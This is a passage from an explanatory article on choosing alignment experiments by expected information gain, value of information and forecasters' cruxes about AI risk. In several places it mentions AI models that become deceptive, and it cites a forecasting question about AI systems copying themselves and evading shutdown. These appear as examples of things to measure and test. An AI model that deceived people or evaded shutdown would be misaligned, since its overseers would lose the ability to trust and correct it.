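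This is a fair objection to the formula as a measure of ignorance, but it matters less for choosing experiments. One run would settle the disagreement between members that predict 0 and members that predict 1, whereas it would take many runs to estimate a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1. The formula scores an experiment higher when we would learn more from a single result, as a selection rule should.

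### Reweighting the predictors after a result

At the start, each of the four predictors has a weight of 0.25, and the uncertainty about which of them is right is two bits. Suppose the team runs Experiment 1 and gets a "yes". Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the predictor gave to this result, and divides by the average forecast of 0.5:

- Predictors A and B: 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.45 each
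- Predictors C and D: 0.25 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.05 each

The entropy of the new weights is 1.469 bits. It has fallen by 0.531 bits, exactly the expected gain. (A "no" would have reduced it by the same amount, with the two pairs swapped. In less symmetrical cases the fall depends on the result, and only the average matches.)

The new weights change the value of every remaining experiment. Running Experiment 1 again with a new random seed would now yield only 0.211 bits, because the weighted forecast has moved to 0.82 and another "yes" is already likely. The gain from Experiment 4 falls from 0.029 to 0.011 bits.

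If the second run nevertheless comes out "no", all four weights return to 0.25 and the entropy rises back to two bits, so a single result can increase uncertainty. Huan and colleagues point out that the expected gain is never negative, but that is an average over possible results. A team that becomes less certain after an experiment hasn't necessarily chosen a bad experiment.

Expected gain refers to a particular question, which so far has been "which predictor is right?" Knowing the answer may not help much to predict the result the team cares about. After a "yes" in Experiment 1, the committee's forecast for Experiment 4 moves only from 0.5 to 0.58. The expected gain from Experiment 1 is therefore 0.531 bits about the predictors but only 0.019 bits about the result of Experiment 4. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes this criticism of BALD, since most users of machine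 learning want good predictions and have no interest in the parameters themselves.

Changing the question can completely change which experiment is best. Huan and colleagues describe a simulation of placing one sensor to study a substance drifting through a square area. The best place for finding the source is quite different from the best place for predicting the later concentration at a given spot. Whether either answer would change a decision is a separate question, about the value of information.

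### Rival models in chemistry

Choosing experiments to separate rival explanations is older than machine learning. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) gives a procedure for researchers who have several possible mechanisms for a process, each with its own equation. After each experiment, the procedure calculates which conditions for the next one would best discriminate between the equations. A modern example is a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or it may attach to the enzyme somewhere else. Both equations can fit the early measurements, but they predict different reaction rates when the molecule is abundant, so the next experiment should use a large amount of it.

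Hunter and Reiner had proposed a simpler rule in 1965, which is to run the experiment for which the models' predictions differ most. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018) describe it in *GPdoemd*, a paper about software for such problems. With two models, the researchers fit both to the data so far, run the experiment under the conditions that give the largest squared difference between the predictions, and fit again. With more models, they can add up the squared differences over all pairs. For a committee of k equally weighted predictors, this sum is k² times the variance of their forecasts, so the rule ranks yes/no experiments in the same order as the variance does.

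Box and Hill objected that Hunter and Reiner's rule ignores noise and the uncertainty in each model's prediction. Two models' predictions might differ by 4 units in one experiment, where the typical measurement error is 8, and by 2 units in another, where it is 0.5. The rule picks the first experiment, although its result would hardly favour either model. Box and Hill instead gave each model a probability and looked for the experiment with the largest expected fall in the entropy of those probabilities. Because the exact fall was hard to calculate, they maximised an upper bound on it. Meeter and colleagues remarked in 1970 that a lower bound would have been more natural. For yes/no forecasts, the exact fall is easy to calculate, so neither bound is necessary.

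Michalik and colleagues argued in 2010 that criteria like Box and Hill's favour experiments that split the models into clumps, and that such experiments can't tell apart the models within a clump. The four predictors have this problem, because A and B make identical forecasts for all four experiments, and so do C and D. However often the team runs these experiments, its expected uncertainty about which predictor is right can't fall below one bit. Olofsson and colleagues consider this a trade-off, since a clear decision between two groups of models can be more useful than weak evidence about each model. The team may not mind whether A or B is right if they share a theory of fine-tuning, but otherwise the pool needs an experiment on which they disagree.

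The same approach works within a single model. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) suggests taking two sets of parameter values that fit the existing data, treating them as rival models, and designing an experiment where their predictions differ as much as possible.

### Estimating the gain

With a small committee and a yes/no result, a spreadsheet can calculate the expected gain exactly. The calculation takes longer when there are more possible results, but a computer can often still list them all. For example, if a team tests one fine-tuned model for 16 unwanted behaviours, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns of "yes" and "no". When the result is a number on a continuous scale, or there are too many patterns to list, teams usually estimate the gain by drawing results at random.

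Random sampling becomes awkward when there are also too many hypotheses to list. The standard method is then nested Monte Carlo:

1. Draw a hypothesis according to its current probability, and draw a result as if it were true.
2. Note the probability of this result under the hypothesis.
3. Draw M new hypotheses and average the probabilities they give to the same result. This is an estimate of P(r).
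4. Divide the number from step 2 by the one from step 3 and take the logarithm.
5. Repeat N times and average.

The estimate is too high on average because of step 4. Underestimating P(r) raises the logarithm of the ratio by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Suppose Experiment 1 had a committee of thousands, half of them at 0.9 and half at 0.1. The true gain is still 0.531 bits. With M = 1, nested Monte Carlo gives 1.27 bits on average, more than a yes/no result can provide. With M = 10 it gives 0.58, and with M = 100 it gives 0.54. Increasing N makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the bias. The bias also differs between experiments. It is zero for Experiments 2 and 3, where all the hypotheses agree, so too small an M can distort comparisons.

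Reducing both kinds of error takes a lot of computation because the method needs N × M evaluations. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for most problems, the mean squared error falls at best with the two-thirds power of the total computation. Making the typical error ten times smaller thus takes about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for ordinary sampling. The paper also describes ways to get back to the ordinary rate, such as training a model to approximate P(r) instead of estimating it from scratch for every result.

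A committee of four predictors avoids the bias, even if the result is a number, because the average of its four probabilities is exact. The bias affects systems that consider a vast number of theories, such as the proposed Scientist AI, in which a trained network would estimate the gain.

### One experiment at a time, or several at once

The five-step loop updates the weights after each result before choosing the next experiment. As Rainforth and colleagues note, this usually works better than fixing all the experiments in advance, because each choice can use everything learned so far. In the high-low game, for example, ten questions, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, narrow the threshold to 1/1,024 of the original range. Someone who had to fix all the questions in advance would need 1,023 to get the same precision.

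Choosing one experiment at a time considers only the next result, so it can miss experiments that are worth running only because of what they make possible later. Suppose there are two tests for deception, one that always works and one that returns coin tosses, and nobody knows which is which. A team thinks a certain model is as likely to be deceptive as not, and it can do only two runs to find out. A calibration run would reveal which test works but nothing about the model, so its expected gain is zero. Applying either test to the model has an expected gain of 0.19 bits. A team that always picks the highest score would therefore start by testing the model and could expect at most 0.5 bits from the two runs together, whereas calibrating first and then using the working test would give the full bit.

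*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns of cases like this, where an experiment with little immediate gain is needed to make later ones more informative. How often this matters depends on the problem. Houlsby and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that looking one step ahead can be nearly optimal. Rainforth and colleagues describe training a neural network on simulated experiments to plan the whole sequence instead. In tests, such networks chose better experiments than the one-step rule, but they need a realistic simulator to train on, and nobody has one for alignment experiments in general. A simpler precaution is to validate the measurements first, whatever score validation gets.

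Alignment teams often can't wait for each result before choosing the next experiment, since a training run may take days and several can run in parallel. But the experiments with the highest individual scores may all provide the same information. Suppose the pool contains a near-copy of Experiment 1, with the same forecasts, and an Experiment 6, on which A and C forecast 0.8 and B and D forecast 0.2.

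| Batch | Sum of the individual gains (bits) | Joint gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 and its copy | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Experiments 1 and 6 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Adding up the scores favours the copy, but this double-counts the information the two copies share. Experiment 6 splits the committee along a different line, so its information doesn't overlap with Experiment 1's. It can also separate A from B, which none of the original four experiments could do.

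*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) scores a batch by its joint gain. Comparing every possible batch would take too long, so the algorithm starts with the best single candidate and keeps adding whichever one raises the joint gain most. The resulting batch is guaranteed to have at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the joint gain of the best possible batch. Calculating the joint gain means covering every combination of results, and b yes/no experiments have 2ᵇ combinations. This is manageable for batches of ten, and above a certain size the algorithm samples combinations at random instead. It needs only the forecasts the predictors have already made.

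Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on images of handwritten digits. In one test they tripled the training set by adding two slightly noisy copies of every image, and the program chose ten images at a time to have labelled. Taking the ten highest BALD scores did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still did well. On the original images, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. A pool of candidate experiments full of variations on one controversial dataset would resemble the training set with copies.

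### What it means to treat a predictor as a hypothesis

In these calculations, "predictor A is right" means that A's forecasts are the true odds of every result in the pool. The calculations also assume that exactly one committee member is right, or that several are and they make the same forecasts. Real predictors, human or artificial, fit these assumptions only loosely.

The calculation assumes that every stated probability is accurate. If "yes" results occur only 70% of the time when A and B say 0.9, and 30% of the time when C and D say 0.1, the real gain from Experiment 1 is 0.119 bits, the same as for the unreliable test. A "yes" should then raise the combined weight of A and B to 70%, not 90%.

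Evidence from biology suggests that this matters for language models. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a hypothesis was true, given the results of related experiments. Half the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance would, but their probabilities were not significantly more accurate than always answering 0.5. Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model to give better-calibrated probabilities and used its expected information gain to choose experiments. This yielded about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as prompting the best leading model to choose. The method used one model's uncertainty about a hypothesis rather than disagreement within a committee, but a committee's score depends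 on calibrated probabilities in the same way.

Unlike a hypothesis, a predictor can also revise its odds as results come in. Suppose A forecasts 0.9 and C forecasts 0.1 for ten similar datasets, and all ten come out "yes". Multiplying the original forecasts favours A over C by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. But C may have made a single mistake that affected all ten forecasts, and would have corrected it after the first few results. It is fairer to collect new forecasts after each result and use those to reweight the predictors.

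New forecasts also have a drawback. If predictors revise their forecasts inconsistently, the final weights can depend on the order of the results, which doesn't happen when the forecasts are fixed. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti made a similar complaint about Box and Hill's procedure in 1983, since the same observations in a different order led to different probabilities for the models.

The fixed-odds assumption also makes the formula attribute a shared forecast of 0.5 entirely to chance, so Experiment 2 scores zero even if its uncertainty is epistemic. To find out which kind of uncertainty the predictors have, we can ask what they would forecast for a second run with a new seed if the first run came out "yes". An answer of 0.5 indicates chance, and an answer near 1 indicates ignorance.

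Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, build this distinction into the score. In their system a language model proposes equations for an unknown process, and a separate program fits the unknown constants in each equation and weighs the equations by how well they explain the data. The next experiment is the one with the largest joint gain:

joint gain = information about which equation is right + information about the constants within each equation

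For Experiment 2, the first term would be zero, but the second could be up to one bit. On four sets of simulated scientific problems, the system ended with smaller prediction errors than other AI research agents and language models working directly from the data. Choosing experiments by the joint gain also worked better than using either term alone. To apply the method to alignment, each predictor would have to provide a model that has adjustable constants instead of just a probability. This is easier for a statistical model than for a human expert.

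The assumption that some predictor is right is harder to drop. The weights always add up to one, so if every predictor is badly wrong (misspecification), the least wrong one still gets most of the weight. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti recommended testing each model separately against the data and discarding any that fits too badly, even if this leaves none. Yuh and colleagues point out that reweighting the equations or collecting more data cannot add a missing one. After every experiment, their system therefore shows the language model where the current equations fit poorly and prompts it to propose new ones.

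## Whether a result would change a decision or settle a dispute

Expected information gain counts every bit the same, whatever the bit is about. A team with a decision to make also needs to know whether a result could change what it does. The value of information measures this. It is how much better the decision turns out, on average, if the team learns the result first:

value = average payoff of the best choice after each result − average payoff of the best choice now

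*Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives a simple example about carrying an umbrella. The chance of rain is 30%, carrying an umbrella costs 5, and getting caught in the rain without one costs 50. Without a forecast, the best choice is to carry the umbrella every day, which costs 5 a day. With a perfect forecast, you carry it only on rainy days, which costs an average of 1.50 a day. The forecast is therefore worth the difference, 3.50 a day.

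### Two training recipes

Suppose a team is deciding whether to adopt a training recipe that is worth 10 if it is safe and −30 if it makes models harmful. The chance of harm is 0.2. Adopting the recipe untested has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and not adopting it has a value of 0, so without a test the team would adopt it. A perfect test would let the team adopt the recipe only if it is safe, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The test is therefore worth 8 − 2 = 6.

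A mild recipe also has a value of 10 if it is safe, but its value is −1 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 0.5. The expected value is 4.5 if developers adopt it untested and 5 if they adopt it only when a perfect test shows it is safe. The test therefore adds only 0.5, although it provides more information than the test of the risky recipe.

| | Risky recipe | Mild recipe |
|---|---|---|
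| Information from a perfect test (bits) | 0.72 | 1 |
| Value of a perfect test | 6 | 0.5 |
| Information from a test that is wrong a quarter of the time (bits) | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Value of that test | 2.5 | 0 |

The difference is clearest with the unreliable test. The risky recipe is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below 25%. A bad test result raises that chance from 20% to 43%, so the team drops the recipe. The mild recipe is worth adopting unless the chance of harm exceeds 91%. A bad result raises it only to 75%, so the team would adopt the mild recipe whatever the result. Testing the mild recipe therefore has no value for the team's decision, even though it provides 50% more bits than the same test of the risky recipe.

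An experiment can also be valuable when the predictors agree. All four predictors gave Experiment 3 a 5% chance of making the model deceptive, so its disagreement score is zero. Suppose the team wants to release the model that the experiment produces, and that releasing it has a value of 10 if the model is honest and −300 if it is deceptive. Without a test, the team shouldn't release it, because the average value would be −5.5. With a perfect test, the team would release the model 95% of the time, and the test would be worth 9.5. For this decision, it doesn't matter whether the 5% comes from chance or from ignorance, because the team would test the model itself.

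Disagreement scores therefore suit research whose uses nobody can list yet. Once a team can name the decision and put rough numbers on the payoffs, it should calculate the value of information instead. The payoffs will often be guesses, but the calculation at least shows which ones matter. For the mild recipe, the unreliable test would be worth nothing unless the loss from harm were more than three times as large.

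### Dividing by the cost

Real experiments need different amounts of resources, unlike the four here. The usual remedy is to divide each experiment's score by the resources it needs and rank by the ratio. Suppose Experiment 1 takes 65 hours on one chip and Experiment 4 takes half an hour. Experiment 1 provides 0.531 bits, or 0.008 bits per hour. Experiment 4 provides 0.029 bits, or 0.058 bits per hour, which is seven times as much per hour.

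Whether Experiment 4 is the better choice depends on what the team could do with the other 64.5 hours. They could run the experiment another 129 times with new random seeds. If the uncertainty in the forecasts is aleatoric, the 130 runs would provide nearly a full bit and show almost for certain which pair of predictors is right. If it is epistemic, every run would give the same result, so the last 129 would add no information. The ratio is a good guide only if there are enough small experiments whose information doesn't overlap.

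Ranking by ratio can also waste a fixed budget. With 100 hours available, a team might first choose an experiment worth 2 that takes 10 hours, leaving too little time for one worth 10 that takes 95. So it helps to compare the final selection with the best single experiment that fits the budget.

If an experiment's value and cost are measured in the same units, the calculation also shows when to stop experimenting: when no remaining experiment is worth its cost. Expected information gain doesn't provide a stopping point because it is measured in bits, which can't be compared directly with costs.

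### Information about the predictions that matter

Between counting all bits and calculating payoffs, there is a compromise, which is to count only the bits about results the team cares about. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* calls this the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The team first chooses a set of target questions, with more weight on those it cares about more. For each candidate experiment, EPIG is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer to a randomly drawn target:

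EPIG = average over targets of [H(target) − Σ P(r) × H(target | r)]

The term in brackets is again an expected information gain, but about the answer to a target question rather than about which predictor is right.

Suppose we want to predict whether a large dataset, too expensive to try out, would make a production model deceptive. Predictors A and C put the chance at 0.7, and B and D put it at 0.1, for an average of 0.4. We could run Experiment 1, on which A and B disagree with C and D, or Experiment 6, on which A and C disagree with B and D.

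| | Gain about which predictor is right (bits) | Gain about the target (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Experiment 6 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The committee's disagreement about Experiment 1 is unrelated to its disagreement about the target. A "yes" favours A and B, but A expects the large dataset to be harmful and B doesn't, so the average forecast for the target stays at 0.4. A "yes" in Experiment 6 raises that average to 0.58, and a "no" lowers it to 0.22. If the large dataset had the payoffs of the risky recipe, a "no" would be barely enough to make the team use it, and Experiment 6 would be worth 0.6. If it had the payoffs of the mild recipe, the team would use it whatever the result, and the experiment would be worth nothing.

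David MacKay proposed the idea behind EPIG in 1992 as mean marginal information gain, according to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021). That paper criticises conventional methods for ignoring which inputs a model will face in use. In classification, the candidate with the highest EPIG is also the one expected to leave the smallest average error on the targets, if errors are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. EPIG's usefulness is limited by the choice of targets, because if a team chooses them from situations that are easy to test, EPIG will favour experiments about those situations.

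The calculation works with a single predictor instead of a committee, as long as one can find out how each possible result would change its predictions. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to a single pre-trained model for tables of data, without retraining it. The model predicts the answer to a candidate question. The method then adds each possible answer to the model's input in turn, as if it were a known fact, and measures how the prediction for the target changes. If no possible answer changes the prediction, the candidate scores zero. One could do the same with a language model that forecasts alignment experiments, or with a person.

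### What would change forecasters' minds about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people for such conditional forecasts about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The questions were about events in the world, and only a few resemble alignment experiments, but the method would work for experiments too.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

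Each participant gave a probability for the catastrophe, P(U), a probability that the crux would come true, P(C), and a probability for the catastrophe if it did, P(U | C). The researchers worked out the probability of catastrophe if the crux did not come true, P(U | not C), from the other three. They scored each crux by

gain = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D is the same divergence that serves to score a committee's disagreement. The institute's name for this score is "value of information", but it contains no payoffs. It is the expected information gain about U, or equivalently EPIG with a single target.

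For example, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% might think there is a 35% chance that AI systems will show they can copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, this person would raise their estimate to 28%, and if they don't, lower it to 15.7%. The expected gain from learning the answer is 0.015 bits of information, or 2.1% of the 0.72 bits this person would expect to gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. This would have been one of the better questions for the concerned group.

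Few questions did much better. The researchers identified the most informative question for each participant, based on that participant's own forecasts. The median value of these questions was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

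The groups also found different questions informative. The most informative question for concerned participants was whether respected alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from the answer. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters had become more worried. Both groups were interested in the views of people like themselves, but they had none of their top five questions in common. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and actual cases of AI systems seeking power.

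The low scores are partly due to arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%. The median sceptic gave only a 1% chance that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown by 2030. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but the sceptics expected to learn little from the question because they thought the finding was so unlikely.

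Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each group expected the other to learn, by combining one group's P(C) with the other's reactions. The concerned group expected the METR question to be about 120 times as informative to the median sceptic as the sceptics themselves did. When one camp thinks an alignment experiment is likely to produce a result that the other considers unlikely but important, the experiment should rank higher than the second camp's own score would put it.

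### Which questions would narrow a disagreement

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. To measure this, Rosenberg and colleagues first defined the disagreement between two forecasts a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a). This is what each person would gain in accuracy by switching to the other's forecast, if the other were right. It simplifies to

disagreement = (a − b) × log [odds(a) / odds(b)]

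where odds(a) is a / (1 − a). The score of a crux, which they call its value of discrimination, is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement once the answer is known:

narrowing = disagreement now − [p × disagreement if C + (1 − p) × disagreement if not C]

The two people may give C different probabilities, so p comes from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means the two should end up closer together, and a negative score means they should end up further apart.

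The best crux by this measure was the METR question. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, who were the median pair:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

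The compromise probability is 22%, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. The study reports this as 1.22 percentage points, but weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of about 1 point. Either way, the best question anyone found would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place. The gap would shrink only if METR found nothing, because Yael would then worry less, not because Blake would be persuaded.

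Blake and Yael need to disagree about what METR will find because two people who give a crux the same probability can't expect its answer to bring them closer together by this measure. Each person's present forecast is the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by the probability they give each answer. If both use the same weights, the present gap between them is the average of the two later gaps, and with the logarithms included, the expected disagreement can only stay the same or grow. So people must disagree about a result before they can expect it to narrow their dispute, which is a good argument for choosing experiments by disagreement. The result must also bear on what the dispute is about.

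The crux with the most negative score shows how a result can widen a gap. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if leading alignment researchers halved their estimates or raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at practically zero and wouldn't change it either way. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, which keeps Riley's average forecast at 30%. But Claire put that chance at only 1%, and at the compromise probability of 5%, Riley will most likely end up more worried and further from Claire.

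After eight weeks, the median concerned forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptical forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the fall in the concerned group owed little to the discussion, as three of the six participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to political and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. They also agreed that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group), so neither group would have learned much from experiments that only show growing ability. The samples are small, and apart from a handful of top questions, the rankings could easily change with other participants.

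*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and larger tournament in which four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. By mid-2025, 38 of that tournament's short-term questions had an answer. *Assessing near-term accuracy* reports that superforecasters and experts had done equally well on them and that both had underestimated progress in AI. The answers therefore gave neither group a reason to defer to the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute still hopes to learn from questions about 2030 whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk. The two groups do agree on some serious risks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's survey from May and June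 2026, found that both consider a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050.

### Looking for better questions

The scores depend on which questions people think of. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better ones by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year and would greatly raise the person's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. The person picked the best event, re-estimated the risk assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for a later year. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for what would count as "yes".

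Eight sceptical superforecasters then rated 13 of these questions and ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions about the years up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The most informative was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. It provided 3.6% of the maximum information, and no popular question provided more than 0.3%. The comparison favours the interview questions a little, because nobody had chosen the popular questions for what they reveal about extinction. One very high rating also substantially raised the top question's average.

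To cut 75 questions to 13, the study's researchers used quick forecasts, about a minute per question, from the superforecasters and from five colleagues standing in for the experts. These forecasts poorly predicted the careful ratings. As a check, the researchers had kept a few questions from the bottom half of the list, and one of these, about companies letting AI do their purchasing, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. A team that screens experiments with quick forecasts should likewise keep a few low-ranked ones to find out what the screening misses.

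### A test of two theories of consciousness

Finding a question on which two sides make opposite predictions is not enough to settle their dispute, because they may still disagree about what the answer means. Adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as a method in which researchers with conflicting models design studies together to test their competing predictions.

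In one of the most elaborate examples, from neuroscience, the Cogitate Consortium tested two leading theories of consciousness and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with frontal areas playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness is the way a network combines information into a whole. Its supporters expect the relevant network to be towards the back of the brain.

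*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* was written by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and many colleagues, including Dehaene and Tononi. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the design, the opposing predictions and how to interpret the possible outcomes, and registered these in advance. Ferrante and colleagues then showed 256 people clearly visible images for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with scanners and, in some patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

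| | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents the image | Frontal areas as well as visual ones | The back of the brain, with frontal areas adding nothing | Visual areas and part of the frontal cortex, but the frontal part lacked some details |
| How long the activity lasts | A burst in frontal areas when the image appears and another when it vanishes | As long as the image is visible | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no frontal burst when the image vanished |
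| Which areas synchronise | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | Areas within the back of the brain, throughout | Frontal and early visual areas, but no lasting synchrony within the back |

The results supported part of each theory but contradicted a prediction its supporters had committed to. The idw press release *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) describes them as a challenge to core assumptions of both theories.

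Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the lasting activity at the back of the brain, and the synchrony might have been missing because too few electrodes were in the right places. Workspace theorists questioned whether participants had consciously noticed the images vanish, since their task didn't depend on it. Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, conceded a bet to the philosopher David Chalmers, as Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* describes. But the bet was about whether anyone would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain by 2023, so losing it didn't require Koch to abandon the theory.

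The argument outside the consortium got worse after the first results came out in 2023. A large group of critics signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the predictions under test didn't follow from the theory's core ideas, so even a successful test would have given the theory little support. There are also many theories of consciousness, so weakening two of them gives little evidence about which of the rest is right. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that lists 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a later count of more than 200 theories of all kinds.

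### How a dispute survives a result

A theory usually needs auxiliary assumptions to predict a result, for instance that the instruments are sensitive enough and that the participants are paying attention. When the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. Under Bayes' rule, the failure mostly lowers confidence in whichever part people trusted least.

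Suppose a believer gives a theory a probability of 0.8 and a sceptic gives it 0.2. The theory predicts a certain signal, which will definitely appear if the theory is true and the measurement works, and won't appear otherwise. The researchers run the experiment and find no signal. What happens next depends on how much both of them trusted the measurement beforehand:

| Trust in the measurement | Believer afterwards | Sceptic afterwards | Gap |
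|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

When both sides only partly trust the measurement, the believer can reasonably go on believing. The believer's trust in the measurement drops from 0.60 to 0.23, while their confidence in the theory falls much less. The gap of 0.6 between the two sides hardly closes, even though everyone is following Bayes' rule and no one is being stubborn or dishonest. The same result would nearly end the dispute if both sides trusted the measurement.

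The forecasters had the same difficulty with the METR question. Most of them agreed that finding dangerous abilities would be bad news, but some concerned participants thought it would be reassuring, because it would show that the tests worked in time. One sceptic pointed out that the abilities might exist only in a very weak form, and that the finding would probably prompt stronger safeguards. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may also picture different events when they imagine a "yes". Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine one that barely meets the question's criteria.

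Agreeing on the interpretation in advance solves part of this problem. It stops people from inventing an excuse after seeing the result, and it makes them state how likely each result would be if they were right, which is needed to reweight the predictors. The predictions about lasting synchrony and the second frontal burst were on record, so nobody could later deny having made them. Outsiders can judge the theories by those predictions even if the theories' supporters don't.

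But an agreement can't make the auxiliary assumptions true, and it covers only the outcomes that people thought of. It also can't settle how central a prediction is to a theory, or oblige anyone to change their mind. So the time before an experiment is often better spent on the measurement than on the wording of the agreement. If two camps disagree about whether a dataset makes models deceptive, they could first apply their test to a model they have trained to deceive and to one they have strong reason to think is honest. If the test tells the two apart, both camps have more reason to trust it, as in the second row of the table. If it doesn't, they learn before running the main experiment that its result wouldn't have settled anything. Even a test that passes may miss a kind of deception that nobody trained into the comparison model, and the losing camp can still raise that objection.

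## Building a committee whose disagreements mean something

In Experiment 1, predictors A and B give "yes" a probability of 0.9, and C and D give it 0.1. Suppose all four forecasts came from asking the same language model the same question with the same prompt. If we asked again, A might answer 0.1 and C 0.9. A "yes" would still raise the weight of A and B by Bayes' rule, but the team would learn nothing from the change in weights, because A and C differ only by chance. The formulas for disagreement would give the same score to four researchers who made these forecasts from two different theories of fine-tuning.

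### What makes predictors differ

| Committee members | What makes their forecasts differ | When the differences are informative |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | Chance in generating the answer | Rarely |
| Copies of one model with different prompts | Wording, and any evidence in the prompt | When the prompts contain different evidence |
| Networks trained from different random starts | Starting weights | Where the training data leave the answer open |
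| Models from different developers | Training data and methods | When those differences bear on the question |
| Statistical forecasters | Choice of variables and equations | When the equations express different theories |
| Human experts | Theory, experience and reading of the question | When everyone has read the question the same way |

Repeated samples show how consistently a model gives an answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 students who put graduate-level science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, 50 times per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

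The students wrote their own prompts, so the data also suggest that rewording may achieve little. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them, typically two or three per question. Some of its consistency also came from the order of the answer options, which is irrelevant to the science.

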